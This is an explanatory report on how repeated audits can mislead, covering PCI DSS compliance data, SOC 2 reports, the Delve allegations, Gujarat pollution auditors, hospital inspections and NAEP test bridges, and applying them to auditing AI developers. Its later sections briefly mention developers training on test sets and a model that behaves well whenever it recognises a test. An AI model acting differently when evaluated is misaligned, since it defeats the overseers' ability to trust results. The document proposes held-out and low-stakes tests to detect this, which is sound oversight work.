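Facebook defined many of the privacy controls that PwC assessed. Shops, banks and other organisations that handle card payments have less freedom to choose their own controls, because the card companies wrote the rules. Their Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) dates from 2004 and includes rules on encryption, passwords and physical access to card data. The version that expired in March 2024 had 12 main requirements and 417 test procedures, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*.

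An organisation must meet every applicable requirement all year, but it has to prove this only once a year. The *2016 Payment Security Report* by Verizon, an American telecoms company that also sells PCI DSS assessments, describes two checks. In the interim validation, the assessor records any faults. The final validation usually takes place after the organisation has fixed them. The repairs took 90 days on average.

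The final pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how organisations behave during the year. The interim result is more informative, because nearly all the organisations in Verizon's data had passed an earlier validation. Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* (2015) found that only 28.6 per cent were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. A failed interim check is not always a lapse, because the previous assessor may have missed the fault or the standard may have since added a requirement.

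The result also depends on when the check takes place. If half of the compliant organisations lapse every six months and none recovers, a check after six months will find 50 per cent compliant, and one after eleven months will find 28 per cent. Verizon's description of the timing has changed. In its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017), passing the interim check meant passing the annual assessment at the first attempt, but by 2024 Verizon was describing a separate check several months before the final one.

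### A rise, a fall and some changed dates

The table shows the share of organisations that met every requirement at the interim check. The control gap is the average share of required controls that were missing. The later figures come from the 2017 and 2024 editions and from Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report* (2018).

| Year | Fully compliant, as dated in 2015 and 2016 | Fully compliant, as dated since 2017 | Control gap, as dated since 2017 | Version of PCI DSS |
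|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 2.0 |
| 2013 | 11.1% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 2.0 |
| 2014 | 20.0% | 37.1% | 7.4% | 2.0 and 3.0 |
| 2015 | 37.1% | 48.4% | 6.8% | 3.0 |
| 2016 | – | 55.4% | 5.8% | 3.1 |
| 2017 | – | 52.5% | 7.2% | 3.1 and 3.2 |
| 2018 | – | 36.7% | 7.2% | 3.2 |
| 2019 | – | 27.9% | 7.7% | 3.2 and 3.2.1 |
| 2020 | – | 43.4% | 4.0% | 3.2.1 |
| 2021 | – | 38.9% | 5.9% | 3.2.1 |
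| 2022 | – | 32.4% | 3.2% | 3.2.1 |
| 2023 | – | 14.3% | 4.5% | 3.2.1 |

In 2017 Verizon moved its early results back by a year and dropped the 7.5 per cent. The original dates look more reliable. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) gave 11.1 per cent as the result for 2013. In 2016 Verizon also wrote that it had used version 3.1 of the standard for its latest results, including the 37.1 per cent, and that version did not exist until April 2015. Compliance rose steeply under either set of dates, but anyone who combines the two will find two different results for 2015. (The 2024 edition also gives 52.2 per cent for 2017 instead of 52.5.)

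Changes to the standard are a weak explanation for the later fall in full compliance. Version 3.2.1 made only minor changes, yet full compliance fell from 43.4 to 14.3 per cent while it was in force. Verizon suggests that preparing for version 4.0, a much larger revision, took up organisations' time in 2023. Assessments since then use version 4.0, so comparing later results with earlier ones would require a round assessed against both versions.

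### Who was in the sample

The early results came from Verizon's own customers. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* describes a database of about 2,400 assessment reports, with about 400 added every year. DeCarlo (2022) notes in *Verizon’s 2022 Payment Security Report Shed Light on Progress and Challenges* that Verizon added data from four outside sources for the 2020 results. The 2024 edition used six sources, including Verizon.

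Each percentage is based on far fewer organisations than the database suggests. The results for individual requirements all correspond to whole numbers out of 139 in 2016 and out of 122 in 2017, so those were probably the sample sizes. By the same method, there were probably 34 organisations in 2022 and 63 in 2023. The two results for 2021 fit a sample of only 18, and Verizon calls that year's analysis insufficiently reliable because the pandemic had reduced the number of reports.

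On these figures, 11 of 34 organisations were fully compliant in 2022 and 9 of 63 in 2023. If both groups were random samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall would run from about 0 to 36 percentage points, so the apparent halving in one year could be almost entirely due to chance. The fall from 2016 to 2023 is too large for that, with an interval of about 29 to 53 points.

But the organisations were not a random sample, and compliance varied by industry and region. In 2016, 61.3 per cent of IT service companies were fully compliant, compared with 42.9 per cent of retailers. In 2017, according to the technology news site eWeek, the rate was 77.8 per cent in the Asia-Pacific region and 52.5 per cent worldwide. A new data source with more retailers or fewer Asian customers could therefore explain part of the fall. Tracking the same organisations over time would show whether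 it did, but Verizon has anonymised the data and publishes only totals.

Verizon also has a commercial reason to emphasise lapses, since they give customers a reason to buy more frequent checks and advice. The outside contributors are assessment companies too, so adding them broadened the sample but didn't remove the conflict of interest. There seems to be no comparable public series from an organisation that doesn't sell assessments. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, can't provide one. It said in *Council CTO on Verizon’s 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) that it neither enforces compliance nor sees the survey results. Verizon acknowledges that its data are biased and may not represent all organisations.

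### One missing control is enough to fail

Full compliance is an all-or-nothing measure, so it is very sensitive to small changes. Version 3.2.1 had 252 detailed requirements. If an organisation has a 99.5 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.995²⁵², or 28 per cent. At 99 per cent, the chance is 8 per cent. With the 4.5 per cent control gap of 2023, independent faults would have left almost no organisation fully compliant, so real faults are concentrated in certain organisations.

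Between 2019 and 2023, the share of fully compliant organisations fell by about half, from 27.9 to 14.3 per cent, but the control gap, which is the average share of controls an organisation was missing, also shrank, from 7.7 to 4.5 per cent. Neither measure accounts for how much each control matters, so an out-of-date equipment list counts as a fault just as an unpatched payment server does.

The control gap can also mislead if the analyst calculates it only for organisations that failed. In 2017 Verizon warned that this gap had widened from 12.4 to 13.0 per cent, although the gap across all organisations had narrowed from 6.8 to 5.8. When organisations with only a few faults fix them and pass, those still failing have more faults on average. Even the widening is doubtful, because if 51.6 per cent of organisations failed and the overall gap was 6.8 per cent, the earlier gap among those that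 failed should have been 13.2 per cent, not 12.4.

Organisations can also raise their compliance by gaming the audit, without much change in their security. In 2018 Verizon warned of "teaching to the test" and described organisations that do the bare minimum to comply.

### What investigators found after breaches

Verizon also investigates thefts of card data. It reported that none of the victims in nearly 300 breaches it investigated between 2010 and 2016 was fully compliant at the time of the breach.

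Most of the victims had never shown that they complied, which weakens this as evidence that compliance prevents breaches. Verizon found that only about 9 per cent of those breached between 2010 and 2015 had previously validated their compliance. If the same share applies to all 300, about 27 had done so. If compliance offered no protection, about eight of those 27 should have been compliant when breached, assuming that 28.6 per cent were still compliant on an ordinary day, as in Verizon's 2015 report. None was, which would very rarely happen by chance.

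The comparison still isn't fair, because an investigator who knows that thieves got in has more reason to keep looking for a fault than an assessor on a routine visit. The standards council argued that a fully compliant company can't be breached, so any breached company must have been non-compliant. On that reasoning, no breach could count as evidence against the standard. Vijayan (2015) called the argument circular, though with some empirical support.

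Results for individual requirements are more useful. Of the organisations assessed after a breach, 80.1 per cent did not meet the requirement to protect stored card data, compared with 23 per cent of those given an interim check in 2016. The difference was much smaller for the firewall requirement, which 66.7 per cent of breached organisations and 81.1 per cent of the others met in the 2018 edition. Some controls may therefore protect card data much more than others, but a trend in full compliance gives them all the same weight.

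### Auditing a period instead of a day

A PCI DSS assessor can detect some past lapses from records that the standard requires. For example, organisations must scan their systems for weaknesses every quarter, so the assessor asks for the last four scans. In 2023, 20 per cent of organisations failed the check for four external scans in the past year. Security testing, the requirement that includes these scans, had the lowest rate of full compliance in every year from 2014 to 2023.

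SOC 2 reports, which many technology companies give their customers, apply this idea more widely. As with PwC's assessments of Facebook, the company describes its own controls and an accounting firm examines them. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists any exceptions.

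Suppose a company promises to check its security logs every day but stops for a month. A Type I auditor who arrives after the checks resume will probably not notice the lapse. A Type II auditor who asks for the records of 25 days picked at random from the year has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of the 30 missed days. If the lapse lasted only three days, the chance is 19 per cent. Successive Type II reports must also cover adjoining periods, because two reports covering January to June of consecutive years leave the second half of the first year untested.

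Certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, normally runs in three-year cycles. Between full audits, the certifier makes smaller surveillance visits at least once a year. On these visits, the auditor can check whether the company has fixed earlier faults and can detect lapses that are ongoing or have left a trace in the records. A company that knows the date can prepare for it, and researchers have measured such temporary effort in hospital inspections. Each visit also covers only part of the system, so a fall in the number of faults between visits may only mean that the auditor looked at a different part. Comparing successive full audits avoids this problem.

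The same choice will arise in the yearly audits that Illinois will require of AI developers from 2028. An auditor who checks the protection of model weights on only one day can't tell whether it was in place in the months before.

### The allegations against Delve

A Type II report is useful only if somebody carried out the tests. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing security audits, of helping its customers get reports without real testing. The writer alleged that the company produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that simply approved them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

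IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes two more specific claims: that conclusions were written before the observation periods ended, and that controls were marked effective despite missing evidence. The allegations draw on an analysis of leaked data. According to the blog Development Corporate, 99.8 per cent of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors.

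Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says it does not conduct audits or issue compliance reports, and that its platform only collects information and helps customers meet the requirements. According to IANS Research, Delve also says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates.

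The identical text is the weaker part of the case, because auditors can reasonably reuse standard wording for similar companies. The claim about dates is more serious, because a conclusion written in March can't rest on tests of a whole period that ends in June. Delve replied that the auditors were responsible, but that doesn't settle whether they did the tests. Their working papers could settle this if they show which records the auditors examined and when. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, considered the allegations specific enough to take seriously but had not independently verified them.

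## Field studies of pollution audits and hospital inspections

Outsiders can't repeat the tests behind the Delve reports, because the periods those reports cover have ended. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers checked auditors' work by sending a second team to take the same readings at the same factories. The checks were part of a randomised experiment on how to choose and pay auditors, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

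### Auditors that factories chose and paid

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

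In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably made up readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its reviews were mostly a formality.

The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 under a reformed system and left 240 under the ordinary one. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the reformed group. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Independent engineers returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year,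 the most accurate half of auditors, judged by the back-checks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, where auditors had no warning that this might happen. The table covers all pollutants. The figures for the reformed system are approximate because they combine several of Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

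| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. On their own, the auditors' reports would have made plants under the ordinary system look cleaner than plants under the reform, when they were probably dirtier.

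The readings for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke) show how auditors misreported. Under the ordinary system, 73 per cent of auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, and only 7 per cent were above it. In the back-checks, 19 per cent were in that range and 59 per cent were above the limit. A plant with a reading just below the limit passes without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than auditors had reported, as would be expected if some auditors had not measured anything. The reform reduced this bunching, but 39 per cent of auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-checks.

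Better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the difference. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system than under the old one.

Temporary cleaning for the audit probably explains little of the 29-point gap between audits and back-checks under the ordinary system. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters that day and switched them off before the back-check. But plants in the reformed group also knew the date and had more reason to clean up, because they couldn't choose a lenient auditor, and the gap in that group was only 5 points.

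### Why the ordinary reports could not show a trend

Audits that understate a plant's pollution can still show whether it is rising or falling. Suppose a plant's true particulate readings over three years are 300, 220 and 400 milligrams per cubic metre, and Gujarat's limit is 150.

| Year | True reading | Auditor who always reports 50 too little | Auditor who always reports just under the limit |
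|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 250 | 140 |
| 2 | 220 | 170 | 140 |
| 3 | 400 | 350 | 140 |

An auditor who always reports pollution as 50 lower than it is still measures changes correctly, even though every reported level is wrong. An auditor who records a reading of 140 every time will report steady compliance even if pollution falls by 80 and then rises by 180. The equation for a changed score treats the auditor as part of the instrument, so in this second case the instrument term I exactly cancels the real change P.

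Real auditors were less consistent than this, but the average pollution they reported under the ordinary system stayed roughly flat through the six seasons of the experiment. It was about 0.3 standard deviations below the average in the back-checks. Nobody back-checked these plants in the first year, so their true emissions may have been flat, rising or falling. Further rounds of the same audits would not have shown which, because a plant could buy a compliant report whatever it emitted.

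Under the reform, reported pollution fell during the first year, jumped at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonuses began, and then fell again. The jump was about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group. Duflo and colleagues attribute it to more honest reporting, although they did not randomise the timing of the bonuses. Someone reading only the audit reports could have concluded that the factories had become dirtier. A company's results can likewise worsen because its auditor has become stricter, as Facebook's probably did in 2019.

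### What happened to the pollution itself

About six months after the last audit visits, a survey measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on several very dirty plants under the ordinary system, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had long records of violations.

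The share of readings within the legal limit was 57 per cent under the ordinary system and 60 per cent under the reform, a difference that chance could explain. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many remained above the limit. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so these plants also risked the most severe punishment. Even an honest audit that reported only whether each plant passed would have missed most of this improvement.

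The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. The results also cover only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

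### Fewer deaths while inspectors are in the hospital

Honest auditors can still get a misleading result if the people they observe behave differently during the visit. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) measured this effect in American hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, visits them unannounced every 18 to 36 months, according to *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation.

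Barnett and colleagues used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, for 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and after. The table shows the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission. The last column adjusts for differences between patients.

| | Inspection weeks | Other weeks | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
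|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points (−0.74 to −0.03) |

For all hospitals, the adjusted difference amounts to about 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in inspection weeks, with an interval of about 25 to 540. Healthcare Dive reports that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths a year by staying equally vigilant all year. That figure is very uncertain. These hospitals admitted about 900,000 Medicare patients a year, according to The Rheumatologist, so the interval in the table corresponds to between about 270 and 6,700 deaths prevented. The estimate also depends on staff being able to keep up the effort.

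Hospitals don't seem to have achieved the lower death rate by turning patients away, because the number of admissions and the patients' characteristics were similar in both sets of weeks. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. When Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real difference was larger than 99.5 per cent of the differences this produced.

It is much less clear what the staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in rates of a common hospital infection, deaths from cardiac arrest or standard measures of patient safety. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the effect did not seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, and that the researchers suspect staff were more vigilant in general. This is plausible, but nobody observed the vigilance directly. Barnett's study also covers only Medicare patients,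 and its confidence interval for all hospitals nearly reaches zero.

Although the inspectors arrived unannounced, staff could change their behaviour once they saw them, so the inspectors could have accurately recorded what they saw and still have described an unusually good week. Barnett and colleagues could detect the change only because Medicare records deaths in every week of the year. They may have underestimated it if hospitals expecting a visit had already become more careful, or if hospitals stayed careful for a while afterwards.

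Temporary effort during inspections, like an auditor's bias, distorts a trend only if it varies from one inspection to the next. A comparison of two inspection weeks will still show the right change if staff reduce deaths by the same amount during both. But if staff try harder in the second inspection because the hospital did badly in the first, the comparison will show progress that ends when the inspectors leave.

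### Which remedy works against which problem

An audit can mislead because a biased auditor misreports normal conditions, or because the audited organization makes a temporary effort and an honest auditor accurately reports conditions that aren't typical. These two problems need different remedies.

| Remedy | Against a biased auditor | Against temporary effort |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body chooses and pays the auditor | Helps | Doesn't help |
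| Unannounced audit visits | Don't help | Prevent preparation, but not a reaction during the visit |
| Unannounced back-checks by another team | Help | Reveal effort that ended before the back-check |
| Records from the whole year | Help only if the auditor reports them honestly | Help if the organisation can't alter them |

Unannounced visits can also make some things harder to assess. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites research on nursing homes in which surprise inspections gave better information about the quality of care, but announced ones could be better for finding organisational problems. An auditor who wants to interview managers about how they make decisions may need to arrange the visit in advance.

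### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers often choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did, and the Illinois law will require them to hire their own auditors. Raji and colleagues apply the Gujarat results to AI, along with evidence from other industries, such as car owners' tendency to avoid emissions-testing stations that fail their vehicles. They conclude that companies ideally should not select or pay their auditors, and suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors or that a central fund pay them.

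Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund to which each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. The fund would select and pay the assessors. Brundage and colleagues also cite the Gujarat experiment, but they don't recommend any payment model for AI because there is so little other evidence.

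Others want licensed private organisations to compete for the work. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies certify developers under government oversight. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that such a system would keep the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their certifiers, including under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in the US House in July 2026. The article instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk.

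Gujarat's ordinary system also had government standards and licensed private auditors who competed for clients, and it failed badly. This is a good reason to doubt that licensing and competition are enough. But the regulator barely checked the auditors' work, so the experiment is not evidence against a licensing system with frequent back-checks.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) describes auditors chosen by the company as acceptable in less critical cases, where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised. Gujarat's pollution tests were also standardised, but standard methods make a false reading easier to expose only if somebody repeats the measurement.

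The small number of AI developers makes some of the Gujarat reform harder to copy. An audit team there could serve up to 15 plants, so losing one client might cost it a fifteenth of its income. An AI evaluator with three equally large clients would lose a third. Evaluators also specialise, for instance in biological risks or in deception by models, so a regulator could choose at random only from those qualified for the task. With so few developers, researchers running an experiment like the one in Gujarat would find it hard to distinguish the effect of a reform from ordinary differences between companies.

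The plants in the experiment were small or medium-sized, and they paid less than a proper audit cost. Large AI companies can easily afford thorough audits, so their auditors would have less need to cut corners to win contracts. But a company that pays a fair price may still prefer a lenient auditor, and a rich company can offer an auditor much more future business.

Paying AI evaluators from a central fund would not make them fully independent, because developers also control access to their models. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators who want to test future models have a reason to avoid findings that might upset the developer, and this applies even to evaluators the developer does not pay. Gujarat could close a plant that did not submit an audit, although about 30 per cent of the plants in the experiment still submitted none each year. A central fund for AI would need similar power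 to require access.

Back-checks are also simpler for pollution than for AI. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings unless emissions have changed, but AI evaluators may disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer, and the developer may update the model between their tests. A back-check of an AI audit therefore needs to use the same model version and scoring rules as the original audit. Judgements about a company's governance may have no correct answer against which to calculate an accuracy bonus.

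More honest reports may also do little to improve safety unless bad results have consequences. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once, so plant owners had good reason to fear an accurate report. An AI developer that risks only criticism may do less in response to one.

The size of the hospital effect does not carry over to AI developers, whose staff do different work under different pressures. But they too could take more care while auditors are in the building, for example by holding safety meetings they normally skip. A developer could also treat a known tester's account differently from a customer's. Brundage and colleagues point out that this would undermine tests of how well a company detects misuse across its whole service. Testers would have to behave like ordinary users, sometimes breaking the company's terms of use, and would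 need legal protection to do so.

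## Designs that make a trend readable

The engineers in Gujarat repeated a sample of measurements to find out how much of a result came from the auditor. Similarly, an auditor who revises a questionnaire can score the same company with both the old and new versions to find out how much of a change came from the revision. The officials who run America's national school tests used this method after a reading test gave a result that few of them believed.

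### A fall in reading scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. In 1986 the average reading scores of the youngest and oldest groups dropped sharply from their 1984 levels. NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, said that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that the 13-year-olds' scores looked normal and that other tests had shown no similar decline. NAEP postponed publication while its staff searched for a cause.

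Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. NAEP had also changed the test's design and procedures since 1984, but the researchers could not estimate the effect of those changes because they had no data from comparable pupils taking both versions in the same year.

A panel of outside experts also blamed the changes. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the school year and had answered more questions about their backgrounds. The panel also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, dissented, arguing that reading really had declined, partly because schools were teaching less phonics. The chairman replied, "Changes in curriculum just don't happen that fast" (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*).

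In 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). They concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988, according to Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). Chall was therefore partly right, but the large drops probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick and colleagues still did not fully understand the results, and NAEP left 1986 out of its published trend.

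A question needs more than the same wording to be a reliable anchor indicator. If an AI auditor keeps nine old questions but adds 91 new ones around them, companies may answer the nine differently. The auditor should also keep the order of the old questions, the evidence it accepts and the time companies have to reply.

### The bridge formula

Let X₁ be a company's score on the old instrument in round one. In round two, the auditor scores the company with both instruments and gets X₂ on the old one and Y₂ on the new one. The published change is Y₂ − X₁. Adding and subtracting X₂ splits it into two parts:

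Y₂ − X₁ = (X₂ − X₁) + (Y₂ − X₂)

The first bracket is the change on the old instrument, and the second is the difference between the instruments in the same round.

Suppose an AI developer scores 62 in round one. The auditor then makes the questions stricter, and the developer scores 54 in round two, an apparent fall of 8 points. The same round-two evidence would score 66 on the old questions.

54 − 62 = (66 − 62) + (54 − 66) = 4 − 12 = −8

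The new questions lowered the score by 12 points, while the developer gained 4 on the old ones. Those 4 points could come from better access, gaming the audit or noise. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the change has a standard error of 2.8, so a gain of 4 is within the 95 per cent margin of about 5.5. The auditor can attribute the published fall to the new questions but can't yet say that the developer improved.

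An auditor who has kept the round-one evidence can also score it with the new instrument. If the result is 53, the developer improved by only 1 point on the new questions (from 53 to 54), and the instruments differed by 9 points in round one. Both calculations are correct. The developer gained more on the old topics than on the new ones, perhaps because it knew the old questions. Publishing both results would let readers see that difference.

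For tests of AI models, the second calculation requires running the new test on the old model. The audit contract therefore needs to guarantee testers access to the old model after the developer withdraws it from sale.

A bridge, which runs the old and new versions of a test side by side, can require a lot of extra testing. When the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) modernised its long-term test in 2004, it randomly assigned pupils to the old or the new version. According to NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments*, about 28,000 pupils took the old version and 46,000 the new one, so the old version made up 38 per cent of the testing. The new version replaced outdated reading passages, moved the background questions to the end and let more pupils with disabilities or limited English take part with special arrangements.

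Nine-year-olds averaged 219 in reading on the old version and 216 on the new one. The 3-point gap reflects the wider group of pupils who took the new version rather than harder questions, because NAEP had set the two averages equal for pupils without special arrangements before adding the others. It was more useful to check whether the new version affected some groups differently, and NAEP found few cases of this. In one, 9-year-old boys averaged 4 points lower on the new version in both reading and mathematics.

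A bridge, in which auditors score the same company on both the old and new versions of an audit, takes less work when they rely on documents, because scorers can read the same files twice. But the company must also answer both questionnaires, and every bridge adds error. If each bridge has a standard error of 2.8 points and the errors are independent, a trend that crosses four bridges has a standard error of about 5.6 points from the bridges alone.

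Auditing the same companies each time keeps changes in the sample from affecting the trend, but it leaves out newcomers. Averaging repeated independent scores reduces noise, although halving the noise takes four times as many scores. An auditor who picks a company because of one bad result should measure it again before any reform could be expected, to allow for regression to the mean.

### Detecting preparation for the test

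American states run their own school tests, and poor results can have consequences for schools and sometimes for teachers. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has much lower stakes. If a state's scores rise faster on its own test than on NAEP, some of the extra gain may come from preparing pupils for the state test.

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) measured the gap by comparing two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic period from 2019 to 2022. The comparison covered reading and mathematics in two grades and excluded cases where a state had changed its test. State scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. Two earlier studies it cites found a gap of about 0.08.

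The gap can reflect more than gaming. State tests and NAEP cover somewhat different material, so if a school teaches a topic better because it is on the state test, NAEP may miss that real improvement. Other possible causes include cheating and schools' choice of which pupils to test.

NAEP's samples are also so small that only about half of the variation in its measured two-year changes is real, so a gap in one state over one period is weak evidence. The researchers could detect the average gap because they had more than 600 comparisons. An AI auditor has only a few developers to compare, so it must ask each model many questions to get precise results.

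An auditor can write 3,000 harmful requests before the first round and divide them at random into three sets, so that the sets are about equally difficult. The auditor uses set A in round one and holds back sets B and C. In round two, it runs both set A and the unseen set B.

| Requests blocked | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 90% | 97% |
| Set B | not used | 92% |

In this invented example, the developer appears to have improved by 7 points on the old requests but by only 2 points on unseen ones, which is within the margin of error of about 2.5. The 5-point gap between the sets in round two is too large to be chance and suggests that the developer trained on set A or prepared for it.

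The auditor has to pay for three sets of questions, and in fields such as biology only specialists can write them. Each set also stops being secret once testers send it to the developer's servers. Even the face benchmark that researchers meant to keep from companies had a public download address. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the test.

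A held-out test can't detect a model that behaves well whenever it recognises any test. To detect such a model, the auditor needs a parallel low-stakes test, with requests that resemble ordinary use, sent from ordinary customer accounts. If the developer improves on the official test but not on this one, the official gain probably doesn't extend to customers. The stakes stay low only if the auditor doesn't use the parallel result to rank or penalise the company.

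Hidden questions are less practical for an audit of internal practices, because the company has to know which records to provide. The auditor could instead publish 60 indicators and score a random 20 after the company has submitted its evidence. A company that had prepared for only 20 of the 60 would meet about seven of those chosen, on average. But scoring a different 20 each round adds noise. If a company always meets half of the 60, its score could change by 25 percentage points between rounds because of the draw alone. It is better to score all 60 every time and choose 20 at random for deeper checks.

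Unannounced visits make it harder for AI developers to prepare for a particular day. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest random spot checks within an agreed period, like those inspectors already carry out at food and drug factories. They warn that developers may need time to vet visitors and arrange secure equipment, and might have to pause large training runs. Unannounced visits also add little when the evidence is hard to alter in advance.

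### Separating the audit's effect from outside trends

A real improvement may have nothing to do with the audit. New laws, cheaper safety tools or a well-publicised accident could lead every developer to improve. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change at the audited companies.

| Average score (invented) | Round one | Round two | Change |
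|---|---|---|---|
| Four audited developers | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Four similar developers without an audit | 44 | 51 | +7 |
| Estimated effect of the audit | | | +5 |

The groups can start at different levels, but the calculation assumes that the audited companies would also have gained 7 points without the audit. Researchers can test this assumption with scores from before the audit. If the audited companies were already improving by 5 points more each year than the other group, the audit probably had no effect.

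Researchers also need to measure companies that nobody audits. They could score these companies' public documents or test their products as customers, without publishing the results or contacting the companies until the study ends. The facial analysis researchers had no initial measurement of this kind for Amazon and Kairos.

Choosing which AI developers to audit at random is a weak design because there are so few of them. Suppose researchers randomly choose four of eight companies for an audit that has no effect. There is still a 1 in 70 chance that those four will show the four largest gains. With three of six companies, the chance is 1 in 20, so even the clearest possible result would be only modest evidence.

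Score changes also vary widely between developers, with a standard deviation of about 21 points across the nine companies in the 2024 and 2025 transparency indexes. With that much variation and four companies in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error for the audit's effect would be about 36 points either way, so a 10-point improvement from the audit would almost certainly go undetected.

Unaudited developers may also copy safety measures published by audited rivals or hire their staff, which would make the audits look less effective. Once a law requires every large developer to have an audit, as Illinois's will, no similar unaudited companies will remain for comparison. Regulators could preserve a comparison for a while by having developers start their audits at different times, in random order.

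Researchers can get more data by comparing controls within a company. They could list 40 internal controls, choose 20 at random for auditing and measure all 40 a year later. But the company might move staff from the unaudited controls to the audited ones. The gap between the two groups would then overstate the benefit of auditing, because part of it would come from neglect of the unaudited controls.

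### What deeper access would add

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The costs below are their rough estimates. The last column is based on their account of what each level can detect, applied here to repeated audits.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What a second round could show |
|---|---|---|---|
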